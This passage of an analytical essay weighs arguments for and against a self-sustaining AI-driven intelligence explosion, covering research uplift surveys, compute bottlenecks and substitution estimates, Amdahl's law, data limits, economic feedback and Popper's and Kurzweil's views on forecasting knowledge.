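With Cunningham and colleagues' other inputs, AI would have to multiply research effort by 11.7 over the 16 points for the loop to sustain itself ($e^{16/6.5} = 11.7$). That multiple is between Cotra's uplift estimate of about ten and the average of about twelve in the October 2026 polls of Anthropic's staff.

However, uplift covers only what researchers produce. Research effort also includes experimental compute, which AI doesn't create. If labour and experimental compute matter equally, as Cotra assumed, and compute stays the same, research effort rises only with the square root of uplift. The last column of the table includes this correction.

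| Reported uplift | Increase per point if all research effort rises equally | Increase per point if compute stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4-fold (low end of a METR survey of technical workers) | 2% | 1% |
| 2-fold (high end of the same survey) | 4% | 2% |
| 4-fold (Anthropic staff, March 2026) | 9% | 4% |
| 12-fold (Anthropic staff, October 2026) | 16% | 8% |

With the correction, even a twelvefold uplift is only about halfway to the threshold. The twelvefold figure is also for an unreleased model, which probably scores higher than Opus 4.8. If that model scores 20 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet rather than 16, the 16% falls to 12%. The fourfold figure has the same problem, because it comes from a survey about Claude Mythos Preview, not Opus 4.8.

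An average over the whole period could also hide a recent rise. Cunningham and colleagues think each index point now adds more to research than it used to, and note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. Reported uplift tripled between the two polls at Anthropic. If Anthropic's best model gained fewer than about seven points in that time, the increase was above 15% per point before the correction for compute. But the second poll was much less formal, so the two are not directly comparable.

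The later reports therefore make it more plausible that the loop is close to sustaining itself, but they don't establish that it does. Better data would help more than a better model. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) attributes experts' disagreement mainly to a lack of strong evidence. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that laboratories give teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experimental compute. An easier option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute or both.

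### Naam's case against an imminent explosion

Ramez Naam, a futurist and science-fiction writer, thinks the loop is much further from sustaining itself. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), Naam estimates that it would have to be five to ten times as strong to do so, compared with about 1.8 times in Cunningham and colleagues' calculation. With their other inputs, Naam's range corresponds to a total uplift of only 1.3- to 1.6-fold over the 16 points, which is far below what Anthropic's staff report but overlaps with the low end of METR's survey. Naam still expects AI to improve very quickly compared with other technologies, and admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated it.

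Smith summarises Naam's case as four arguments, which do not all bear on the same premise:

- **AI can automate only short pieces of research.** Naam bases this on data from OpenAI. It counts against the first premise, that AI will do research as well as the best humans, but only for now. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, cites Anthropic's report that Claude led more than 26% of the company's AI research work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February.
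- **Each gain in AI ability buys a smaller speed-up.** This directly contradicts the second premise. But discoveries can get harder while each new model also becomes more useful for finding them, and the combined effect could go either way.
- **Faster progress takes exponentially more compute and money.** Research effort has in fact roughly tripled every year. This would stop an explosion only if AI could not supply enough of the extra effort itself.
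- **Progress has not sped up.** This was a reasonable reading of the public data in September, but METR's assessment of Anthropic in November makes it much harder to defend. Garicano and Imas, who share Naam's doubts about an explosion, also find that progress has accelerated.

The second argument is the most important, but the evidence is still too weak to settle it. *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (Naam, October 2026) questions whether large numbers of agents working in parallel bring dramatic gains. *Lossy self-improvement*, by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert in Interconnects, similarly argues that the more compute and agents a laboratory puts on a problem, the more repetition and loss it gets.

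In Jones's model this means a low $\lambda$, which lowers the return to research. Halving $\lambda$ from 1 to 0.5 halves the return if $\beta$ is unchanged. Copies of one AI model may well duplicate more of each other's work than people with different training and interests do, so a return estimated from human researchers could be too high for AI researchers.

Patel expects large gains anyway because he thinks people have overlooked many discoveries that were already within reach. His example is the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which researchers published in 2017. Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, has told him that people could have invented it two years earlier. If many such ideas remain, millions of persistent AI researchers could find them quickly, producing a burst of progress. Once those ideas ran out, the pace would again depend on how quickly new discoveries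 get harder to make.

### Thorstad's demand for evidence

Thorstad argues that exponential or faster growth, continuing until machines exceed people by as much as people exceed mice, is so unusual that its defenders need very strong evidence, though he doesn't claim that it is physically impossible. His paper gives four more reasons for doubt: ideas get harder to find, a single bottleneck can hold up the whole process, resources and physical laws set limits, and large increases in computing power have brought only modest increases in performance.

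Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond without putting the fish back. The easiest fish to catch go first, and even a better angler has to fish for the ones that remain. He therefore rejects the suggestion that diminishing returns affect only human researchers. He argues that even a small decline in research productivity would become very large over many rounds of self-improvement.

He is right that AI researchers face the same supply of remaining discoveries. But their number and skill also compound with each round of improvement. For chips, the difficulty of research rose 14% per doubling, which compounded to an 18-fold rise over 43 years. A workforce that also doubled each time would easily have kept up. His argument holds only if the return to research is below 1, and his evidence from drugs, crops and chips doesn't establish that for AI.

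Thorstad's point about performance rests on work by Thompson and colleagues (2022), who studied chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the search for oil. In each field, computing power grew exponentially while performance improved in a roughly straight line. Thorstad adds that the number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, yet few people would say that computers became 33 million times as intelligent. This is a fair objection to treating intelligence as proportional to hardware, but a weaker one to an explosion, because, as Ord notes about chess ratings, a straight line on one scale can be an exponential on another. Cunningham and colleagues avoid this problem by asking only how much an index point adds to research. Stretching or compressing their ability scale would change two of their three numbers, but not the product.

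Thorstad's criticism of earlier arguments for an explosion is stronger. He objects that Chalmers's comparison of Alan Turing with an average person is drawn from a single moment at the beginning of computing, before anyone had used up the easy ideas. The comparison also equates skill in designing computers with intelligence, although many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent and still could not have done what he did.

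Bostrom wrote the rate of improvement as design effort divided by "recalcitrance", the difficulty of further improvement. He gave examples of how recalcitrance might stay low, such as training an AI on a much larger library. Thorstad accepts that such improvements are plausible, but replies that each may bring only a short burst of growth. Showing that fast growth will last through many orders of magnitude is much harder than showing that it can happen for a while.

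Thorstad's case is strongest against an intelligence explosion that continues until machines are vastly more intelligent than people. He allows that diminishing returns may not seriously threaten research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge. The fast takeoff that Davidson and Houlden forecast, in which a few years of AI progress happen in one year, needs much less sustained growth than the hypothesis he disputes.

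### Picking the apples within reach

Progress could also stall because AI quickly finds all the improvements it can. *An apple-picking model of AI R&D* (Tom Cunningham and Manish Shetty, 2026) formalises this possibility. It starts from the common observation that AI agents working alone on an algorithm often make rapid gains at first and then run into sharply diminishing returns.

Suppose a training program has 100 possible improvements and today's AI can find 30 of them. Ten times as many agents might find those 30 in one day instead of ten, but they wouldn't find any of the other 70. A measurement on the first day would show AI speeding up research enormously, while one a month later would show almost no effect. An early speedup therefore doesn't reliably predict steady acceleration.

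Evidence on current models partly fits this picture. According to Cunningham and colleagues, recent models usually outperform people on optimisation problems, even when the people have 8 to 40 hours, but often fail at complex debugging. The best reply to the apple-picking argument is that the next model can find improvements the current one cannot. The process continues if the first 30 improvements help produce a model that can find 40 more, but fades out if that model can find only 5. The argument is therefore a strong reason to distrust extrapolations from a single model, but it does not rule out an explosion over several generations.

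### The argument from computational complexity

The computer scientist Drew McDermott and others have tried to support the claim of diminishing returns with mathematics. Computational complexity theory describes how fast the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. Suppose the work doubles with each extra city on a delivery route. A computer a thousand times as fast can then handle only about ten more cities in the same time. If the difficulty of designing an AI grows in a similar way, even a huge increase in intelligence brings only a small improvement in the next design. Ed Felten, writing on the Princeton CITP blog, found diminishing returns of this kind in machine design "very plausible", though he said nobody could know for sure.

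Naam used a milder version in an earlier essay. Suppose that a machine twice as intelligent is four times as hard to design, and that a designer of intelligence 1 can produce a machine of intelligence 2. That machine can do twice as much design work, which is enough to produce one of intelligence 2.8. The next reaches 3.4, and the series never gets past 4.

The pseudonymous writer Gwern replied to Naam and others in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, which breaks the argument into premises and disputes each one. The first premise is that intelligent agents mostly have to solve problems this hard. Gwern answers that the theory usually concerns exact solutions in the worst case, but real agents can settle for good approximations. For instance, a route through 1,904,711 cities is known to be within 0.05% of the shortest possible one. In Naam's example of chemistry, chemists also use approximations,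 which take far less computation than solving the physics exactly.

Another premise is that the best agent can solve only slightly larger problems than its rivals. Complexity theory is designed to leave out how fast a particular program runs on a particular machine, and those speeds can differ enormously. In Naam's series, every generation also has the same amount of time and computation. A machine of intelligence 4 that could use twice the resources would produce one of intelligence 5.7, so the limit of 4 holds only if resources stay fixed. The extra resources have to come from somewhere, which is a problem for an explosion that relies on software alone.

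The remaining premises are that slightly better performance brings only slightly greater rewards and that these small rewards don't accumulate. In Gwern's chess example, a program rated 3,358 would score about 94% against Magnus Carlsen at his peak rating of 2,882 and would win about 99.8% of five-game matches. Human brains have about 113 times as many neurons as cat brains. Each extra neuron presumably added less than the one before, but the increase had immense consequences for the world.

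Gwern's reply rebuts the claim that complexity theory makes powerful AI impossible. It is less effective against the narrower claim that self-improvement slows down, because an AI can be far more capable than people and still improve more slowly with each generation. Complexity theory cannot settle whether that slowdown happens, since nobody has shown which kind of problem designing an AI is. Researchers have directly measured one steep diminishing return, in that each 15-point gain on the Epoch index requires ten times as much effective compute. But Cunningham and colleagues already include this in their elasticity of 6.5, so it is not a separate reason for doubt.

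## Whether compute, data and training time hold the loop back

The third premise of the explosion argument is that only AI's own ability limits the rate of improvement. But AI researchers also need chips to run experiments, data to train models on, and time to train them. If Tadepalli is right that research compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration, chips are already an important part of the loop. Whether a shortage of chips could stop the loop depends on how well extra thinking can make up for running fewer experiments.

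### Thinking instead of experimenting

Economists call two inputs substitutes if plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other, and complements if it can't. Research labour and experimental compute could be either. Researchers with more time to think can plan an experiment better, or try an idea on a tiny model first, so labour can replace some compute. But if the only way to judge an idea is to train a large model with it, extra researchers without extra chips would mostly add to the wait for compute.

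Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, combine labour $L$ and experimental compute $E$ into research effort $F$ with a standard formula:

$$F = \left(\gamma E^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + (1-\gamma) L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

Here $\gamma$ is the weight on compute, and $\sigma$, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily one input can replace the other. The inputs are substitutes if $\sigma$ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. When $\sigma$ equals 1, the formula becomes the Cobb–Douglas function that Cotra used. The table shows how much research effort rises when labour grows and compute stays fixed, with both inputs weighted equally.

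| $\sigma$ | 10 times the labour | 100 times | 10,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.3 times | 30 times | 2,550 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 10 times | 100 times |
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 1.98 times | 2.0 times |
| 0 | no change | no change | no change |

When $\sigma$ is 0.5, no number of researchers can more than double research effort. This limit matters because software improvements supply more AI researchers but no more chips. Whitfill and Wu work out when software improvements alone could still produce an explosion once AI can replace human researchers. If $\sigma$ is above 1, the return to research has to exceed 1, as in the simpler models. If $\sigma$ is exactly 1 and the weights are equal, the return has to exceed 2. If $\sigma$ is below 1, discoveries have to get easier as they accumulate. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, because a fixed staff of human researchers could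 then also have produced an explosion.

### Two estimates from the same data

To estimate $\sigma$, Whitfill and Wu collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They assumed that each company chooses the cheapest mix of researchers and compute. If researchers become 1% more expensive relative to compute, the company should therefore raise its compute per researcher by $\sigma$%, so the slope of a line through the data estimates $\sigma$.

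They did this in two ways. The first counts compute in raw operations, which became far cheaper relative to wages over the decade. Companies bought so much more of it that wages became a smaller share of their spending. This gives a $\sigma$ of 2.58, which would make compute and labor strong substitutes.

The second way is to count how many experiments near the size of its largest models a company could run with its research compute. Those models grew so quickly that the cost of each experiment rose faster than wages, yet companies did not shift their spending towards researchers. This gives a $\sigma$ of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If $\sigma$ is zero, extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

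The data are too weak to favour either answer. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024, that it was a third of training compute at every company in every year. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate of nine times training compute for the same company and year. A constant error would not change $\sigma$, but a ratio that shifted over time could distort both results. The second result is especially vulnerable because a fixed ratio means that the number of large experiments never changes in the data. Its equation also has training compute on both sides, so its very close fit to the data is little reason to prefer it.

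The first result is also less solid than it looks. When Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices differently, the estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89, below the dividing line. They describe the results of all their checks as qualitatively similar, but this one removes the evidence that the inputs are substitutes.

Randomised trials like those Cunningham and colleagues suggest would give much better evidence, and Whitfill and Wu plan to run some. The teams would need very different amounts of labour. With equal weights, doubling only the labour raises research effort by 47% if $\sigma$ is 2.58, by 41% if it is 1, and not at all if it is 0. A trial that doubled labour could therefore detect perfect complements ($\sigma = 0$), but it could hardly distinguish the other two cases. With a hundred times the labour, effort rises about 35-fold if $\sigma$ is 2.58 and tenfold if it is 1. No company can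 give a team a hundred times as many people, but it could use AI agents instead, which Cunningham and colleagues suggest as a cheaper design.

To decide between the two ways of counting compute, the trial would also have to vary the size of the model the teams are trying to improve. If teams need ten times the compute to make the same progress on a model ten times as large, the second way is right. If small experiments still work, the first is closer to the truth.

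AI might also loosen the limit by getting more out of each experiment. If researchers can reliably extrapolate from experiments a thousandth of full size, they can run a thousand times as many useful tests on the same chips. A fixed advantage doesn't affect whether growth explodes, but one that kept growing could. Growth models that assume a rising number of equally able AI researchers leave this out. Ord says they describe a "labour explosion", not an intelligence explosion, and may understate what smarter AI could do.

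### Methods that only pay off at scale

Compute could also limit progress by determining how much a new method helps. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to account for an earlier estimate that language-model training became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They took a small modern model, removed recent innovations one at a time, and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same accuracy. Most innovations saved less than half the compute. Together they made training 7.9 times as efficient as with an LSTM, the main design for language models before the transformer. Multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7, so combining results from isolated tests can greatly exaggerate progress.

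Gundlach and colleagues could explain less than a hundredfold gain at small scale, even after adding published estimates for innovations they did not test. They then trained LSTMs and transformers of several sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grew with compute. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. Extrapolating to 2023 training budgets, they estimated that the switch from LSTMs to early transformers reduced the compute needed by a factor of 352.

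A second change that depended on scale was a better rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more training text, which contributed another factor of 3.7. Including smaller gains, Gundlach and colleagues reach a total factor of 3,360. The two changes account for 88% of that total on a logarithmic scale.

If this is right, much of the apparently steady flow of new ideas was a few old ideas becoming more valuable as companies bought more chips. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of a company that trains the same kind of model with more compute every year and never changes its methods. Its efficiency appears to grow by 63% a year when compared with an LSTM, but stays at twice that of an ordinary transformer.

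The return to research, which is growth in efficiency divided by growth in research effort, would then be overestimated, because some of the growth in efficiency came from larger training runs. New methods would also stall without more training compute, because companies could not run them at the scale where they work well, and researchers might never notice them. A method that is excellent at large scale can look mediocre, or even harmful, in a small test.

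The historical claim is better supported than the exact numbers. The largest model in the experiments had only 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and the factor of 352 comes from extending the fitted curves far beyond that size. A small error in the slope would change the factor a lot. The study also ends in 2023 and leaves out reinforcement learning, which has driven much of the progress since.

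Cunningham and colleagues accept that past progress favoured large scale, and use an extreme example to illustrate what this could mean. Suppose ability is

$$C = \min(A, T) \times T$$

With 10 units of training compute $T$, raising algorithm quality $A$ from 5 to 10 doubles ability from 50 to 100. Raising it from 10 to 1,000 adds nothing, because there isn't enough compute to use the better algorithms. Doubling the compute to 20 would then raise ability to 400. An AI that kept improving its algorithms on a fixed stock of chips would stay at 100.

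But in an appendix they offer another explanation, which reverses cause and effect. Companies may have discovered methods that work at large scale because they were buying more compute every year. They had little reason to look for methods that make the most of a fixed budget, and nobody could have tested methods for budgets that did not exist yet. If the supply of chips stopped growing, or if an AI had to improve itself on a fixed supply, research might turn to small training runs. Economists call this kind of shift, in which research responds to the resources available, directed technical change. Rapid self-improvement would then still be possible, but it would need different discoveries from those of the past decade.

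This is plausible, but the record of academic researchers is a partial test of it, and it is not encouraging. They have always worked with small budgets and had good reason to improve small training runs, yet gains at that scale stayed below a hundredfold. However, they had a tiny fraction of the resources that automated research would have. Because past gains depended on scale, there is good reason to doubt forecasts that extend the efficiency trend to a world with fixed compute, but that dependence isn't enough to predict how fast progress would be there.

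### When one step stays slow

When AI can improve only one of two equally costly training processes, overall efficiency can at most double. Research that alternates between writing code and waiting for models to train has the same kind of ceiling. Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law. If AI speeds up a share $p$ of the work by a factor $s$, the overall speed-up is

$$\frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

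When $p$ is one half, this gives the same numbers as the $\sigma = 0.5$ row of the earlier table, because necessary steps done in sequence are complements.

The formula also shows how quickly a growth spurt fades. If coding takes up half of research time, the first tenfold improvement in coding speed makes research 82% faster, the second adds 9%, and the third adds less than 1%. A 1% improvement in coding speed makes research 0.5% faster at the start but only 0.01% faster after a hundredfold improvement, so the feedback through coding is then fifty times weaker. Anyone measuring progress early on might mistake the spurt for the start of an explosion.

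A spurt can continue if AI takes over more of the remaining work. Speeding up 90% of research allows at most a tenfold gain, while speeding up 99% allows up to a hundredfold gain. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth as long as AI automates further tasks fast enough. So a step that is slow today is a weak objection unless AI will be unable to speed it up for a long time.

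Testing new model designs may be such a step. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking results takes few resources, such as making a finished model run faster, and least where it takes many, such as changing a model's basic design. Yet Gundlach and colleagues estimate that a single design change, from LSTMs to transformers, produced 72% of the measured efficiency gains on a logarithmic scale, so AI may help least with the kind of research that has improved efficiency most.

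Cunningham and colleagues describe tests by METR in July 2026 that are consistent with this. AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as quickly as possible. The agents found their first improvements cheaply, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. People kept finding improvements, at an estimated cost of $2,500 for each 1% of extra speed. The agents' progress curve comes from a single run, so the point where it levelled off is uncertain.

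In Interconnects, Lambert uses Amdahl's law to argue for what he calls "lossy self-improvement", in which AI becomes central to its own development but friction takes away so much of the gain that progress looks more linear than exponential. One source of friction, he says, is that agents are good at improving a single score, while the best researchers make many ideas work together without damaging the model elsewhere. He also recalls that during his doctorate, from 2017 to 2022, researchers were very excited about software that would design models automatically, but it never changed his work.

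Lambert also thinks coordination limits the value of extra agents. A researcher gains a lot from three or four, and some people can use thirty or forty, but few could think of 300 useful tasks every day. Finally, Lambert expects people to keep deciding which projects get billions of dollars' worth of compute, but concedes that this friction is not substantial by itself.

His account works well for the early stage of automation, when people still assign the work. It is weaker as a forecast, because an AI that could choose good tasks would remove the limit of 300 a day. Lambert expects AI to run into the same problem soon, but he gives little evidence for this beyond the agents' similarity to one another. Amdahl's law doesn't imply a straight line either. It gives a ceiling for a fixed division of labour, and the ceiling rises whenever AI takes over another step.

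### Data and training time

More efficient algorithms may not help if a model has nothing new to learn from. In a 2025 essay that Cunningham and colleagues cite, Beren Millidge argues that most algorithmic progress is progress in data, including better filtering of pretraining text. It seems a company can make the gain from filtering only once. The evidence on the size of that gain is mixed. Gundlach and colleagues report that the developers of one carefully selected dataset claimed a tenfold gain in efficiency, but that most older web datasets are within a factor of three of one another.

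Data for the later stages of training may be easier to expand. Reinforcement learning needs tasks and a way to mark the answers, and AI could help to build both. In programming and mathematics, where a computer can mark the answers, a shortage of human writing need not stop the loop. The shortage is more serious for abilities that need human judgement or measurements from the world. Ho and colleagues, who produced the 22,000-fold estimate, also argued in 2024 that most algorithmic progress lets models get more out of the same data. If that continues, data will limit progress less than the amount of available text suggests.

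Training time is harder to reduce. Forethought's calculations suggest that the need to retrain models would slow a software explosion without preventing it. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) cites a forecast that the largest training runs will probably stop getting longer by around 2027, and a 2023 study which found that companies can improve a model significantly without expensive retraining. But a company that never retrained would be limited by how much it could still improve the same underlying model.

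Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. He called the delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, 2026).

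The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks the effect on AI progress will be tiny. In its model, dangerous capabilities arrive a median of only two to three days later, though the group suspects this estimate is slightly too low (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Anthropic's research continues during the delay, so the company can keep finding better methods.

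The same model predicts much larger effects from a rule that keeps each new AI out of capabilities research for a time. A 14-day wait, applied throughout a takeoff, would postpone full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Waits of 60 to 90 days would postpone the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These figures are medians of very wide distributions, but the larger effect makes sense because a waiting period lengthens every cycle of the loop, while a single late training run adds a delay only once.

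### Better AI pays for more chips

So far we have assumed that the supply of chips is fixed. In the economic loop that Davidson and colleagues (April 2026) model, better AI pays for more chips. These can be used for training, for experiments or to run more AI researchers, so the loop relieves several of the shortages at once.

Cunningham and colleagues give a condition for the combined loops, and a rough calculation shows how much difference the money could make. They put the strength of the research loop at 0.56, where 1 is enough for self-sustaining acceleration. Let $y$ be the proportional increase in a company's budget from one extra point on the Epoch index. If compute supplies half of research effort, and data play no role, acceleration sustains itself when

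$$0.56 + 6.5y + (0.5 \times 6.5y) > 1$$

The second term is money for training compute, and the third is money for research compute. The condition holds if $y$ is above about 4.5%. A one-point gain in ability has to raise research effort by 15% if there is no economic loop, but the estimated 9% rise is enough if the gain also brings in about 4.5% more money.

Nobody has measured $y$, so we can't assume it meets even this modest-sounding condition. Cunningham and colleagues report that revenue at the leading AI companies has grown about threefold a year, but investors provide most of the money these companies spend, and investors respond to expectations as well as ability. The condition also assumes that investment in compute rises in proportion to the budget. One company can buy more chips without raising their price much, but if every company tries at once, they mostly bid up the price until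 someone builds more factories and power stations.

The economic loop is therefore more powerful than the software loop but slower. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* estimates about a 50% chance that better software could sustain acceleration by itself, about 65% for better chip technology and about 80% for producing more chips. These figures are judgements, but if they are roughly right, a shortage of compute is more likely to delay an acceleration than to prevent it.

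Capital could run out before the loop gets that far. If AI companies' annual spending reached 1% of world output and then tripled every year, it would exceed all of world output in a little over four years. Falling chip prices allow compute to grow faster than spending, but spending can't outgrow the economy indefinitely. Basil Halperin, an economist who worked on both models of the economic loop, calls this running out of GDP. Companies could escape the limit if AI made the economy grow much faster, but that would require AI to have large effects well beyond AI research.

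Politics already limits the loop. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report in The Economist that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Cancelled projects over the previous three years were worth $85 billion. Governments can also interrupt the loop later by delaying a model's release. A company that can't sell its best model has less to spend on the next one, so even minor restrictions can slow progress if progress still depends on buying more compute.

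## Whether knowledge can grow on a mathematical schedule

Chips, money and training time are all inputs to research. Even if AI companies had as much of each as they wanted, knowledge might not grow in proportion. Critics often say that knowledge does not grow on a mathematical schedule, which can mean at least four things:

- Nobody can know today what people will discover tomorrow, as the philosopher Karl Popper argued in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957).
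- Discoveries come at irregular times and get harder as a subject becomes more complex. Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves argued this in a 2011 article.
- Research effort that grows exponentially brings only steady, linear progress, according to the AI researcher François Chollet.
- Growth that looks exponential is really the early part of an S-curve and will level off, according to the physicist Theodore Modis.

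Popper's claim is about what the discoveries will be, while the others are about how fast they come. Someone could accept Popper's claim and still expect twice as many discoveries next year as this year.

### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Allen and Greaves, Chollet and Modis were all replying to Ray Kurzweil, who did propose a mathematical schedule. Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, argued that technology speeds itself up because each generation of tools helps people to build the next. He estimated that the rate of technical progress was doubling every decade, and that the twenty-first century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. (A steady doubling every decade gives only about 15,000, but Kurzweil expected the doublings to speed up too.)

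His model of computing has two equations. $V$ is the computing speed that a fixed sum of money buys, and $W$ is the world's knowledge of how to build computers:

$$V = c_1 W \qquad \dot{W} = c_2 V$$

In Kurzweil's model, computer speed is proportional to knowledge, $W$, and knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computer speed. This gives $\dot{W} = c_1 c_2 W$, which is exponential growth with a constant doubling time. Kurzweil then added spending on computers, which was also growing exponentially, so the growth rate grows exponentially too. (His equations imply this, although the formula he prints at the end grows more slowly.) He compared this with data on 49 calculators and computers. Speed per dollar had doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years from then until 1966, and about every year by 2000.

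These data can't show whether knowledge ($W$) grows in proportion to computing power ($V$), which is the claim the critics dispute. Kurzweil had no separate measure of $W$, so he assumed it was proportional to $V$. But he also wrote that innovations generally multiply each other's effects. If so, a constant number of innovations per year would make computers exponentially faster, while knowledge, counted in innovations, would grow linearly.

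*Review of Kurzweil, 'The Singularity is Near'* adds that the many exponential charts in Kurzweil's later book look cherry-picked, because he doesn't mention the technologies that didn't follow his law. Even Moore's law was partly a schedule that people worked to meet. The philosopher Alfred Nordmann points out in *Singular Simplicity* (2008) that chip manufacturers adopted it as their road map and spent vast sums to keep up with it.

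### What Popper's argument rules out

Popper's target was "historicism", his name for theories such as Marxism that claim to discover laws of history and to predict its course. McDonough (2021), in *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*, sets out the argument in five steps:

1. The growth of human knowledge has a strong influence on history.
2. No rational or scientific method can predict how scientific knowledge will grow.
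3. Therefore nobody can predict the course of history.
4. Therefore there can be no theoretical history comparable to theoretical physics.
5. Therefore historicism fails.

Popper defended the second step by arguing that anyone who could fully predict a discovery would already have made it. The blogger naimisha_forest illustrates this in *Can we predict the future course of history?* with the example of the internet. If someone in 1957 had had a clear idea of the internet and how it would work, it would have been part of the knowledge of 1957. Popper admitted that this reasoning was not a proof, but said he had a formal proof that no scientific predictor, "whether a human scientist or a calculating machine", can predict its own future results. So the argument applies to AI too, although a machine does not need to predict its discoveries to make them quickly.

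Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that the second step is true only by definition. If "future knowledge" means whatever people don't know yet, then nobody knows it now. That doesn't show that there will be any, or that people can't foresee a discovery in outline. At the start of the twentieth century, some people predicted television without knowing how to make one. Lagerspetz's *Predictability and the growth of knowledge* (2004) defends Popper against some of his critics but concludes that his argument relies on a weak form of historicism.

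A more important problem for forecasts of AI progress is that "how knowledge will grow" can mean what people will add to it or how fast they will add to it, and Popper's reasoning covers only the first. An insurance company can predict roughly how many customers will die next year without knowing which ones. Similarly, someone might predict how many problems mathematicians will solve without knowing any of the solutions.

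Another of Popper's arguments does apply to the rate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains that he distinguished laws, which hold universally, from trends, which can change or reverse when their conditions change. Astronomers can predict eclipses far ahead because the solar system is isolated and repetitive, but society is neither. Popper accepted conditional predictions, which state what will happen if certain conditions hold. Kurzweil's law is a trend that he treated as a law, whereas Cunningham and colleagues' threshold for self-sustaining acceleration is a conditional prediction.

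The content of a discovery can also affect the rate of later ones. A forecaster in 2015 could not have accounted for the efficiency gains from the transformer. But such discoveries can prove pessimistic forecasts wrong as well as optimistic ones. McDonough gives the example of Thomas Malthus, who predicted mass starvation because he could not know how much people would later learn about producing food. Popper's argument therefore supports a forecast of slow progress no more than it supports a forecast of an explosion.

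### Many problems or one missing idea

Unpredictable discoveries can still add up to a predictable total. Suppose there are 400 unsolved problems, and each has a 10% chance of being solved within a year, independently of the others. The expected number of solutions is 40, with a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{400 \times 0.1 \times 0.9} = 6$$

In about two years out of three, the number of problems solved will be between 34 and 46, though nobody can predict which ones. If ten times the effort means ten independent tries at each problem instead of one, the chance of solving each rises to $1 - 0.9^{10}$, or 65%, and about 260 will be solved in the first year.

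The result depends on the problems being independent. If all 400 instead need the same new method, which has a 10% chance of being found each year, the average is still 40 solutions in the first year, but the actual number will be either 0 or 400.

Now suppose that progress depends on one indispensable insight, which researchers have a 10% chance of finding each year. The median wait is 6.6 years, because $0.9^{6.6}$ is about one half, but there is a 10% chance that the wait lasts less than a year and a 10% chance that it lasts more than 22. The table shows what happens if research effort rises tenfold.

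| What ten times the effort provides | Chance of success in the first year | Median wait |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times as many independent tries | 65% | 8 months |
| About three times as many, because researchers partly duplicate each other's work | 28% | 2.1 years |
| No extra tries, because everyone has the same ideas | 10% | 6.6 years |

In the first row, the insight will probably come much sooner, but its date is no easier to predict relative to the length of the wait. The same is true when several insights are needed in a row. Five of them, each with a 10% chance per year, take 50 years on average, and ten times as many independent tries reduce this to about five years.

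The unpredictability of discovery is not by itself an objection to an intelligence explosion. Critics also need to argue either that more effort doesn't make a discovery much more likely, or that one missing idea blocks everything else and more effort of the present kind won't find it.

The second possibility is hard to detect in advance. Suppose there is a 50% chance that existing methods can find the insight, and that if they can, they have a 20% chance of doing so each year. The chance in the first year is again 10%, so this case looks the same as the simpler one until someone increases the effort. Ten times as many tries raise the chance to 45%, but effort beyond that hardly helps, because the chance can never exceed 50%.

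The first possibility depends on how well research divides among many workers. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls this a critical and overlooked parameter for whether a singularity will happen. Copies of one model that all think of the same approach would be close to the last row of the table. But an AI company can give its agents different starting points, tools and instructions, so they need not think so alike even if they all run on the same model.

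### The complexity brake

Allen and Greaves argued that progress would be slow as well as unpredictable. In extracts reproduced in *Existential risk from AI*, an online collection of notes, they write that major conceptual breakthroughs "don't arrive when predicted". They also describe a "complexity brake", meaning that as scientists learn more about a natural system, they need more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories to make further progress. Their main example, quoted in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011), is the brain, where researchers find more variation between neurons the closer they look. They expected the brake to end eventually, because the brain is finite, but not soon.

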